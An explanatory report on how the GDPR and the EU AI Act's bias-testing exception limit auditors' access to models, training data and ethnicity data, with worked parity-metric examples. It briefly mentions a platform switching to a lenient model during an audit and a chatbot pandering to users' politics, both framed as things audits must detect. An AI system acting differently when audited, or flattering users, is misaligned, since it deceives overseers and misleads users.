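# How privacy law limits access to algorithmic models and training data, and what this does to bias auditing

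## What is a bias audit, and what does the auditor need to see?

A decision model is a computer program that turns facts about a person into a score or a yes-or-no answer, used, for instance, to decide whether to shortlist a job applicant or which student's grant to investigate. Some are short lists of rules that officials wrote by hand. Others are produced by machine learning, in which software searches past records, called training data, for patterns that predict an outcome. A bias audit tests whether a model's decisions or errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men or people of different ethnic origin.

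An auditor needs information about the model, which companies tend to guard as a trade secret, and information about the people the model was used to assess, which privacy law protects. In the European Union, that law is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When an audit fails for lack of access, the remedy depends on whether trade secrecy or privacy law was the barrier.

### Who carries out the audit

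Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their relation to the organisation under audit. An internal auditor is on its staff. A hired auditor comes from an independent firm, under a contract that sets the scope of the work. Outside auditors, who include university researchers, journalists, campaign groups and sometimes regulators, have no such tie. Cen and Alur call the hired auditor "external" and the outside one "third-party", while Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, refer to first-, second- and third-party audits.

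More independent auditors tend to have less access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists internal teams as having a full view of the model and its training data, and trusted independent firms as having a partial one. Researchers, campaign groups and users can only test inputs and observe the outputs. Regulators have closer to full access, at least in principle. Zaccour and colleagues note that data protection authorities may have the legal power to run such audits, but may lack the resources and usually investigate by other means.

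### A worked example

Suppose a parole board uses a model to flag prisoners who are likely to commit another crime, and an auditor later learns which prisoners did. The invented figures below form a confusion matrix for each group, which counts the model's correct and incorrect predictions.

| Group and outcome | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, did not reoffend | 80 | 320 | 400 |
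| A, reoffended | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| B, did not reoffend | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| B, reoffended | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Among prisoners who did not reoffend, the model flagged 80 of 400 in group A (20%) and 70 of 200 in group B (35%). These shares are the false positive rates, and they differ by 15 percentage points. Prisoners in group B who did not reoffend were 1.75 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group A.

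A number that compares groups in this way is a parity metric. Two of them recur throughout the literature. Reading the upright bar as "among", they are:

Selection-rate difference = P(flag | B) − P(flag | A) = 200/400 − 140/500 = 50% − 28% = 22 points

False-positive-rate difference = P(flag | B, did not reoffend) − P(flag | A, did not reoffend) = 70/200 − 80/400 = 15 points

The selection-rate difference is also called "demographic parity" or "statistical parity difference". A positive result here means that group B is flagged at a higher rate, which hurts B if a flag delays release and helps B if it leads to a job interview.

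To compute the difference in false-positive rates from individual records, the auditor needs each person's group, the model's prediction for that person and the real outcome. Computing the difference in selection rates doesn't require the outcome.

Either of the last two columns may be missing. Outcomes are often known only for the people who were checked. At DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, a risk score directed investigators to students who might be claiming the higher grant for living away from home while staying with their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) had data on 298,882 students but a verified outcome for only 3,179, so it compared selection rates instead.

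The group column is harder to fill. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, though not on sex or age. The first investigations into DUO lacked data on students' migration background and relied on surnames and rough assessments until the national statistics office supplied figures, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Those figures were only totals for groups of students. Gaps also arise outside European privacy law. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its rules forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex. The calculation therefore leaves out applicants whose race or sex the employer never recorded, as Cen and Alur explain.

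### Why a gap is not yet discrimination

Zaccour and colleagues treat parity metrics as a starting point for diagnosis. There are good reasons to claim no more for them, the simplest being that chance affects the measured gap. With the 600 harmless prisoners in the example, sampling error puts the true gap somewhere between about 7 and 23 points. With a tenth as many people (8 flags among 40, and 7 among 20), the measured gap is still 15 points, but the range runs from about −9 to 39, so the auditor cannot tell which group fares worse.

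A real gap may also arise without unjustified bias. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model's output can correlate with gender merely because gender correlates with something relevant to the task, such as education. The plain metric cannot distinguish this from unjustified bias. A model with a gap of zero may still be biased, because it may favour a group on one variable and penalise it on another, so the two effects cancel in the totals.

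An audit's result can also depend on the choice of metric. In the table above, group B has the higher false positive rate. But of the people the model flagged, 80 of 140 in group A (57%) never reoffended, against 70 of 200 in group B (35%), so a flag was more often wrong for group A. An auditor could therefore accuse the model of bias against either group. A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts. The news organisation ProPublica found higher false positive rates for Black defendants. The developer replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belonged to. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude from the dispute that auditors should state the test before running it.

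A neutral-looking rule that puts one ethnic group or sex at a particular disadvantage may be indirect discrimination. As Holstege and colleagues explain, EU law still allows the rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An audit can measure the disadvantage with parity metrics, but a court or regulator has to decide whether it is justified.

### What each level of access reveals

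The most limited access an auditor can have is to published documents, such as manuals, impact assessments, and descriptions of how the developer built and tested the model. These can reveal a questionable variable or a group that nobody thought to test. But the auditor can't calculate any rates from them, because they contain no decisions about actual people.

**Aggregate tables**, such as the eight counts in the example, let an auditor calculate both parity metrics without seeing any personal records or the model. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices to examine the tax administration's fraud model for childcare benefit, and Zaccour and colleagues report that its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. However, the auditor has to trust whoever did the counting, and cannot break the groups down further or check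 whether some other variable explains the gap.

**Queries** let the auditor feed the model inputs and record the outputs. They are especially useful for a bias audit because the people can be fictitious. The auditor assigns each one to a group, so nobody has to disclose their ethnicity. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 pairs of CVs through each language model it tested, with one CV in each pair signalling a Black applicant and the other a white one, and measured the difference between the two groups' callback rates.

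Invented applicants, however, may not resemble real ones. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that the error in the measured gap can grow in proportion to the distance between the population the auditor assumes and the one the model serves. The company could also cheat. Cen and Alur write that query results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the company runs the same model for the auditor as for everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how a platform could switch to a more lenient model during the audit and switch back afterwards.

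**Individual records** of real decisions spare an auditor from relying on invented applicants. An auditor can use them to compute any metric, examine small subgroups and compare people who are alike in other respects. ProPublica obtained such records on COMPAS through a public records request. Individual records are also the most intrusive data an auditor can request, and organisations often remove some of the data before release, which can distort the result.

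**Training data** can show that a group hardly appears in the records the model learned from, or that past decisions about that group were already skewed. But an auditor can't tell from the data alone how the finished model behaves. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, gives the example of a hiring system, where the same training data can produce a discriminatory model or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it.

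**Model internals** include the weights (the numerical settings that training produces) and the intermediate calculations. An auditor can use these to investigate why a gap arises, and sometimes to rule a problem out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which it does not. Finding that the user's politics cannot be recovered from the chatbot's internal calculations would be much stronger evidence that it does not pander.

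The terms in that paper's title come from software testing. Black-box access lets auditors only query a system, white-box access gives them its full internals, and grey-box access lies between the two. Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access for documents, code and training data. They argued that auditors who can only query a system will miss rare failures and struggle to explain the ones they find. Cen and Alur argued the same year that auditors need at least query access, because queries test the actual product as a crash test does a car, but that full access to everything else is often unnecessary.

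The two positions differ less than they seem to, because an auditor can measure a 15-point gap from outputs alone but usually needs more than outputs to explain it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still describes black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations, although it covers the safety of the most advanced AI systems, not bias.

For bias audits, though, the scale from black-box to white-box access leaves out the most important item, which is data about the people the model scores. An auditor can calculate the parole model's false positive rate for each of two groups from eight counts of prisoners, sorted by group, prediction and outcome, but not from the model's weights alone.

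### Why leaving out the group column does not prevent bias

Withholding people's ethnicity and sex from a model, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", does not ensure fairness, because other variables, known as proxies, carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites first names on a CV, which reveal gender, and combinations of features such as a person's browsing history.

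DUO's score used three variables: the type of education, the student's age, and the distance to the parents' address. It did not use ethnicity, but vocational students and students living near their parents received higher scores, and both groups included more people with a non-European migration background. The score was in use from 2012 to 2023 and covered more than 350,000 students. According to Holstege and colleagues, the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years.

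Language models can infer ethnicity from much fainter clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs without names and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested scored between 0.925 and 0.997 at identifying the intended ethnicity, where 1 is perfect. Across 18 models, the CVs with markers of Chinese and white men tended to do best.

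A model may be able to infer a candidate's background without acting on it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) kept the declared language identical in 620 CVs, and nine models still recovered the intended background about three times in four. But when the models scored the CVs for a job, any common ethnic effect was less than 0.13 points out of 100. When a model had to choose between two equal CVs, the results looked like severe discrimination, but this disappeared once the model could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues did allow ties, so forced choice does not simply explain away their result. The safer conclusion is that a model may still be biased after a column is deleted, and that testing is needed to find out.

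Deleting the column that records a protected characteristic, such as race, makes bias harder to test for. The model can still treat groups differently by using variables that correlate with that characteristic, but the organisation no longer holds the data needed to detect it.

In the European Union, anyone who wants to fill that column must take the GDPR into account. This regulation, adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It binds controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use such data, and the firms that process data on their behalf. It also covers public bodies. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found DUO in violation over its algorithm, according to DataGuidance's legal-news item *Netherlands*. Companies outside the EU are covered if they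 offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation, and Cen and Alur give the maximum fine for severe violations as €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An outside auditor who obtains people's records and decides how to analyse them normally becomes a controller too, with a controller's duties.

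## What does the GDPR forbid a bias auditor to do?

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen CVs and wants to know whether it disadvantages applicants from an ethnic minority. A university offers to check. The employer has 1,000 CVs from the past year and a record of the 280 applicants the model shortlisted, but it never asked the applicants their ethnicity.

The applicants can't run this check themselves, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision, not the share of each group that the model rejects. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, points out that indirect discrimination can stay hidden from both the victim and the organisation. The employer may still be liable, because liability depends on the effect of a practice, not the intention behind it.

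The GDPR does not prohibit bias audits as such. Most of its rules restrict how the employer and the university carry out an audit, and they can comply with some planning. The serious obstacle is Article 9, which forbids using data on ethnicity unless one of ten exceptions applies. The debate about audits concerns the 2016 text. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks them on the original text.

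### Who answers for the data

The GDPR governs the "processing" of personal data, which EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines to include collecting, storing, consulting, combining, disclosing and erasing it. Sending the CVs to the university is processing, and so is working out which applicants belong to the minority.

Replacing the names with numbers doesn't change this. *AI Meets the GDPR* (Smuha, 2025) gives the example of a company's staff list with numbers instead of names, where a colleague's gender and hobbies may still be enough to single that person out. A CV contains far more detail, so removing the name normally leaves pseudonymised data, to which the GDPR still applies.

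The university's duties depend on who decides why and how to use the data. According to Smuha, the controller is whoever decides the purpose and the essential means: which data to use, about whom, for how long, and who receives them. If the employer decides all of this and the university only does the calculation, the university is a processor, acting on the employer's behalf. If the university designs the study for its own research, it is a controller. If they plan the study together, they are probably joint controllers. These roles depend on each party's actual influence over the decisions, even if the contract labels them differently.

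Being a processor is easier for the university because it can rely on the employer's legal grounds. But the employer then chooses what the university may test, as it would with a hired auditor. A university that wants an outside auditor's independence has to satisfy the law in its own right.

### Using job applications for something other than hiring

Every controller needs a lawful basis to process personal data, and Article 6 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lists six. A private employer would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which requires that the applicants' interests do not override the employer's. Wanting to know whether a hiring tool breaks discrimination law is a fairly strong interest. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a public university would more likely rely on a task in the public interest, which EU or national law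 must lay down.

The next restriction is **purpose limitation** under Article 5, which forbids further use of data that is incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. Applicants sent in their CVs to get a job, but Article 5 treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if the researchers apply the safeguards in Article 89, so the university's study should pass. An employer that wants to reuse the CVs for something else, such as retraining the model, has to weigh the factors in Article 6(4), including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for applicants.

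The same principle restricts how data gathered for an audit can be used. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of an employer that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then also uses the data for other purposes. This would violate both the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

**Data minimisation** limits the university to the data it needs to answer its question. To compare selection rates, it needs each applicant's group and the model's decision, but not names, addresses or the text of the CVs. To check whether education explains a gap, it also needs each applicant's education, and to rerun the model it needs all the model's inputs. The university therefore has to choose its question before it asks for the file, and can't request every column to search for patterns.

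But minimisation doesn't always mean less data, because Article 5 also requires data to be "adequate". A sample too small to distinguish bias from chance is not adequate for an audit, so the university can argue that it needs all 1,000 applicants. Under Article 89, it must still use data that identify nobody if such data would serve the research equally well.

**Storage limits** may cause more trouble. A controller may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, and once the employer has filled the post, it has little reason to keep the unsuccessful CVs. Deleting them promptly obeys the law but destroys the records of most of the people the audit is about. Article 5 permits longer storage solely for research or statistics, with safeguards, but somebody has to arrange this before the CVs are due to be deleted, usually before anyone suspects bias.

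Finally, if the university is a controller, the employer is disclosing personal data to a third party. The employer needs a lawful basis for handing over the file, and the university needs one for using it. Both must protect the data, be open with the applicants about how they use it, and be able to show that they complied. A cautious legal department may refuse to do this work, but Articles 5 and 6 do not oblige the employer to refuse.

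### Why sex is easier to test than ethnicity

These steps would be enough for an audit of bias by sex or age. EU equality directives protect sex, age and four other characteristics that are also special category data under the GDPR: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation (van Bekkum, 2025, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*).

Sex and age are not on the Article 9 list, so Article 9 does not ordinarily prevent an employer from testing its model for bias against women. However, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), a Dutch version of an article first published in 2023, notes that a broad reading of "health", "genetic" or "biometric" data might sometimes include sex or age.

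Ethnicity is different because Article 9 prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin". The employer has no ethnicity column, so the university might propose guessing each applicant's background from surname and place of birth. The EU's Court of Justice made this much harder to defend in case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022.

The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including details of the person's spouse or partner. The declarations did not record anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader who learns that Mr X lives with Mr Y can infer it. The Lithuanian court asked whether this was enough for Article 9 to apply, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data*. The Court of Justice held that it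 was, because data that disclose sexual orientation indirectly are also special category data. The legal blog Inside Privacy called this a very broad interpretation in *Special category data by inference*.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the ruling to support their view that an organisation may not infer its applicants' ethnicity from other data. Taken literally, the Court's reasoning could make any set of CVs special category data even before anyone analyses it, because a surname can reveal ethnic origin. The audit would involve special category data either way, because the university would be assigning an ethnicity to each applicant.

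### The exceptions to the ban

Article 9(2) lists the ten exceptions. Several, such as those for medical care and public health, are irrelevant to recruitment. The others either depend on the applicants' agreement or require something that neither the employer nor the university can supply alone.

**Explicit consent** is generally invalid when an employer asks job applicants for their ethnicity to test its model, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude. Consent counts only if people give it freely, and applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. This conclusion is in line with guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the national authorities cooperate.

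They suggest that the employer could instead ask the rejected applicants after filling the post. These applicants have less to fear, and the model had shortlisted some of them, so a comparison is still possible. The university could also ask them itself and keep the answers from the employer, which would further reduce the pressure. It would need the applicants' contact details, and they would need to believe that the employer wouldn't see their answers.

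A sample may be misleading even when everyone in it has given valid consent. Suppose, in this invented example, that a model shortlists 240 of 800 majority applicants (30%) and 40 of 200 minority applicants (20%). The university asks all of them to take part, and 60% of majority applicants agree, whether or not they were shortlisted. Among minority applicants, 80% of those shortlisted agree, but only 40% of the rest, who are less willing to help the employer. The university then has data on 480 majority applicants, of whom the model shortlisted 144 (30%), and 96 minority applicants, of whom it shortlisted 32 (33%). A gap of 10 points against the minority can thus become a small gap in its favour.

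Two narrower exceptions are of little use to bias auditors. The first covers legal claims. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer may be able to analyse ethnicity data for its defence, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the exception applies to concrete disputes, not to lawsuits that might arise one day. The second covers obligations under employment and social security law, and applies only where EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises the processing. Dutch law, for example, lets employers use health data when helping sick employees return to work. Article 88 allows member states to make specific rules on staff data for "equality and diversity in the workplace", so a national parliament could have authorised bias audits this way.

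Fighting discrimination is plainly in the public interest, but an employer can rely on the exception for **substantial public interest** only if an EU or national law provides a basis for it. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. The EU has since passed such a law in the AI Act, whose exception for bias testing is now in Article 4a.

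The exception for **scientific research and statistics** is the most promising for the university. It also depends on an EU or national law, but that law need not mention algorithms or discrimination. For example, Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research with special category data without consent if the researcher's interest substantially outweighs that of the people concerned. The university would have to show that its study is genuine research and that it needs ethnicity data, and apply the Article 89 safeguards, such as pseudonymising the records. The employer could supply the CVs and the model's decisions, but it could not use the research exception to build its own register of applicants' ethnicity.

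If none of these exceptions is available, the university can still send the model invented CVs, as in the experiments on language models. Van Bekkum adds that an audit without sensitive data may sometimes be enough, for example by testing whether migrants in general are worse off. Such a test gives a first impression but cannot reveal the effect on a particular ethnic group. After C-184/20, even a list of birthplaces might need careful handling. Published statistics on ethnicity by postcode are a poor substitute because they describe everyone who lives in an area, not the people who applied.

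### Criminal records, police and courts

Some employers also ask about criminal convictions, and a screening model may use the answers. Article 10 covers convictions separately from special category data. A controller may use them only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. An applicant's consent is not enough by itself.

A national law that allows the employer to check convictions when hiring doesn't necessarily allow a university to study them. The university's easiest course is to ask the employer to remove the convictions before sending the file. The university can still compare selection rates without them, but if the model relies on convictions, it can't rerun the model on the real applications or check whether convictions cause the gap in those rates.

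Article 2 of the GDPR excludes police, prosecutors and criminal courts when they process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. Directive 2016/680 covers this work, through the national laws that implement it, and permits these authorities to use ethnicity data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. An outside researcher who obtains the records is not such an authority, so the GDPR, including Article 10, governs the researcher's copy.

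### Did the GDPR already allow bias testing?

Legal scholars disagreed about whether employers and other organisations needed a new exception. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that they did, because consent often fails, the exception for legal claims is too narrow, and the other exceptions depend on legislation that nobody had passed. They also point out that courts and regulators must interpret the exceptions restrictively. The Dutch government seems to have read the law the same way, since it announced in 2020 that it intended to permit the use of such data in certain cases to prevent discrimination by algorithms. In 2025 van Bekkum still knew of no national law in Europe that allowed this.

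Lilla Farkas, Katayoun Alidadi, Yamam Al-Zubaidi and Timo Makkonen, who specialize in discrimination law, suggest that data protection law is no real barrier to collecting equality data. Makkonen expected consent to become the most common legal basis for collecting it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cited all four in 2023 but wrote that they had found no detailed legal reasoning for this more permissive view.

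The drafting history doesn't settle whether the GDPR allows collecting special category data to combat discrimination. In 2013 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested making explicit that it does, but the legislators did not add this. They may have rejected the idea, but a request to make a permission explicit can also imply that it was already there.

The two camps also seem to have different situations in mind. The equality specialists wrote mainly about ethnic statistics and monitoring in general, where a survey can ask people who lose nothing by refusing. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote about an organisation that tests its own model on people who depend on its decision. Their argument is stronger for the employer in the example, because Article 9 requires a law and there was none. The permissive view is more convincing for the university, at least in a country with a general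 research law. In both cases the GDPR allowed legislators to permit bias audits, but for years they did not do so.

Whether the GDPR should ban the processing of data such as ethnicity is disputed. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a reading of the GDPR as "preventive protection against discrimination", because an employer that never learns an applicant's ethnicity cannot deliberately use it against them. The paper acknowledges that the ban becomes a problem when the data are strictly necessary to detect discriminatory effects. A model can produce such effects even when nobody has the data, as the DUO case showed.

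Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius see one strong argument for an exception, that it would let organisations find and correct discrimination they can't currently measure. Regulators would benefit too, but researchers would benefit only if organisations shared their data. But European courts treat merely storing personal data as an interference with privacy, and a leak of people's religion or sexual orientation could do serious harm. A company might use the data for marketing, or claim to be fighting bias as a pretext for collecting it, and the police might demand access. An organisation that finds bias also might not be able to remove it.

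Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found the choice difficult. In *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, a short summary of their work, they recall that one would sometimes phone the other after a night's sleep to say that the risks were too high after all. They concluded that the balance is a political decision.

### How the United Kingdom and the United States differ

The United Kingdom made that decision in 2018, while it was still an EU member. Schedule 1 of its Data Protection Act lists substantial public interest conditions. According to *What are the substantial public interest conditions?* by the ICO, the British regulator, these provide the basis in UK law for relying on Article 9(2)(g). As enacted, the condition on equality of opportunity or treatment lets an organisation use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to review whether groups are treated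 equally, with a view to promoting equality.

A British employer could therefore use ethnicity data to test its screening model without consent. It could not use the data to make decisions about particular applicants, or in a way that was likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. It would have to stop using a person's data if that person asked in writing. It would also need an ordinary lawful basis, as the amended UK text of Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, now states expressly. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list other places outside the EU with a similar exception: Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa.

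American lenders face a comparable restriction under discrimination law rather than privacy law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to ask applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. But mortgage lenders have to collect data on race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor discrimination, and a lender may ask for such data to test its own compliance. For most car loans and credit cards, no such records exist, so auditors usually estimate race from surnames and addresses.

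## What does the EU's 2026 exception for bias testing allow?

Under the GDPR alone, the employer in the CV example could rarely use its applicants' ethnicity to test its model, because the most suitable exceptions in Article 9 required a separate law and there was none. The AI Act first provided one in Article 10(5), which allowed the developers of certain AI systems to use special category data to look for bias. Article 4a has replaced Article 10(5) and extends the permission to organisations that use AI systems, such as the employer. Outside auditors cannot rely on Article 4a, and organisations that rely on it are not allowed to give them the data.

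### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a software firm sells a CV-screening model to an employer, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own model is both. A deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a system, though van Bekkum notes that the Act doesn't define "substantial".

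Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Existing EU product rules cover some of these systems, and Annex III lists the others, including those used in education, recruitment, essential services, policing, migration and justice.

Article 10(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures to correct this bias. Article 10(5) let them use special category data for this purpose.

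Van Bekkum considered the exception useful to providers testing their data during development, but limited in scope. It covered bias in datasets, not bias from an algorithm's design or use, and deployers could not rely on it. For example, if a Greek firm rented a recruitment system to a Dutch employer, the firm could use ethnicity data but might know little about the Dutch applicants. The employer would have access to the applicants but would not be allowed to use data on their ethnicity.

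Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it and inserted Article 4a. The new regulation entered into force on 27 July.

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The duties for most systems on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same date for the checks that deployers must carry out. The EDPB had expressed concern about the delay and asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The exception already applies, so that providers can test their systems before they have to.

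### What deployers gained

Article 4a(1) keeps the old exception for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) extends it, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. EU legislators gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can shut some groups out of public services.

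In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told Breeze, a Dutch dating app, that it could, and must, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk, so van Bekkum concluded that the old rule, Article 10(5), would not have let Breeze use ethnicity data to do this. Article 4a(2) would allow that use.

Article 4a(2) also seems to cover more kinds of test than Article 4a(1). Article 4a(1) still refers to Article 10(2), which is about datasets, whereas Article 4a(2) refers to harmful bias without mentioning datasets, so the employer can probably compare the decisions its model made about real applicants. The firm that sold it the model can examine only the data used in development, according to van Bekkum's reading of the old text.

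Both paragraphs apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines partly by their ability to infer outputs from inputs. Software that follows hand-written rules seems to fall outside this definition, although van Bekkum warns that the boundary depends on context. This matters for public bodies, which mainly use rule-based systems. A benefits office might be allowed to test a machine-learning model for ethnic bias but not a checklist that its officials wrote, even if the checklist disadvantages the same people.

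Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. An employer that chooses not to test its model does not breach this article, though it remains liable under discrimination law.

The lack of a duty also makes it harder to comply with the GDPR. The employer needs both a lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception to the ban in Article 9. Van Bekkum considered "legal obligation" the most plausible basis for providers, because Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires them to examine their data. Deployers have no equivalent obligation, and providers arguably have none until December 2027. A private employer would therefore probably have to rely on legitimate interests, tell applicants about the test and let them object. If many objected, the remaining sample could be unrepresentative.

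### The conditions for using the data

Anyone relying on Article 4a may use special category data only as far as is "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum interprets this phrase through the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which requires a precisely defined purpose and the least intrusive measure that still achieves it. The employer should therefore specify the bias it is looking for, such as a lower shortlisting rate for a particular minority, and use data from no more people than the test needs.

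The 1,000 applications in the earlier example came from 800 majority and 200 minority applicants. If the true shortlisting rates are 30% and 20%, a sample of this size has roughly an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. A company with 100,000 applications could start with a random sample of about this size. It would have to justify collecting more, for instance because it wanted to detect a smaller gap.

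Article 4a(1) then sets six conditions, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). All six must be met:

- **(a) No adequate alternative.** The employer must be unable to do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. If a statistics office can supply totals for each ethnic group, as it did for DUO, the employer may not need the exception. Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble real ones statistically. Making representative ones requires some real records first, and van Bekkum suggests that the exception could cover this step.
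- **(b) Limits on reuse.** The employer must use technical measures to restrict reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation. It could keep ethnicity in a separate file, under code numbers, that its recruitment software cannot read.
- **(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data, and the employer must document their access. In practice, this means a small testing team that excludes the recruiters.
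- **(d) No access by other parties.** The employer may not send the data to others or let them see the data in some other way.
- **(e) Deletion.** The employer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It cannot keep them for routine checks in later years, and nobody can use them afterwards to verify the original result. Anonymous totals can survive.
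- **(f) Written reasons.** The employer must explain, in the processing records that the GDPR already requires, why it strictly needed special category data and why other data would not have been enough.

The employer still has to obtain the data. It can ask applicants without needing their consent as the legal ground, but they can refuse to answer, so the sample may be just as skewed as in the earlier consent example. It could instead infer ethnicity from surnames or birthplaces, which Article 4a does not expressly forbid. But the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the Court of Justice has held that no single criterion determines ethnic origin. Van Bekkum knew of no established best practice for choosing between people's own descriptions and categories that others assign.

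### Can an outside auditor see the data?

The Act does not define the "other parties" in condition (d). A university that designs its own study is clearly one of them, because it is a separate controller. It is also neither the provider nor the deployer of the employer's model, so it cannot itself use Article 4a. The same is true of a journalist or campaign group.

Whether the employer may give a hired auditor access to the data is unsettled. An auditor that only follows the employer's instructions is a processor, and Article 4 of the GDPR excludes processors from its definition of "third party". If "other parties" means the same thing, the employer may give the auditor access. Condition (c) fits this reading, since it requires people with access to be authorised and bound by confidentiality, but not to be employees. A stricter reading could also prevent the employer from storing the data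 with an ordinary cloud company, which would be odd for a rule that requires state-of-the-art security.

On the other hand, the legislators did not use the GDPR's defined term, and courts interpret exceptions to Article 9 narrowly. When the legislators rewrote the provision in 2026, they left this condition almost unchanged.

Neither Van Bekkum's article, which analyses the same condition in Article 10(5), nor the legislators' explanation of Article 4a discusses hired processors. Van Bekkum concludes that a provider may not build a data-sharing platform but may receive anonymised data from bodies that collected them legitimately, such as statistics offices. A trusted third party that already holds the data might be an additional safeguard. The permissive reading seems more workable, but a cautious employer may restrict the test to its own staff until a regulator or court decides.

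Condition (d) also prevents deployers from sharing the sensitive data with providers. If the Dutch employer finds that its rented model disadvantages a minority, it can tell the Greek firm the shortlisting rates but cannot send it the ethnicity data behind them. The firm then has to find the cause without knowing which applicants belonged to which group. Van Bekkum considers cooperation between deployer and provider essential when they are separate organisations.

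An outside auditor can still use the GDPR's other exceptions, such as explicit consent or the research exception, because condition (d) applies to data that an organisation processes under Article 4a. Regulators have separate inspection powers.

The employer could also give the university a confusion matrix for each group, or just the number of applicants and shortlisted candidates in each. If the groups are large enough that these totals identify nobody, the totals are anonymous and condition (d) does not apply. However, the university would have to trust how the employer assigned applicants to groups.

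### How wide should the exception be?

The European Commission proposed a looser test in November 2025 than the legislators eventually adopted.

| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
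| Test for providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Test for everyone else | No exception | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |
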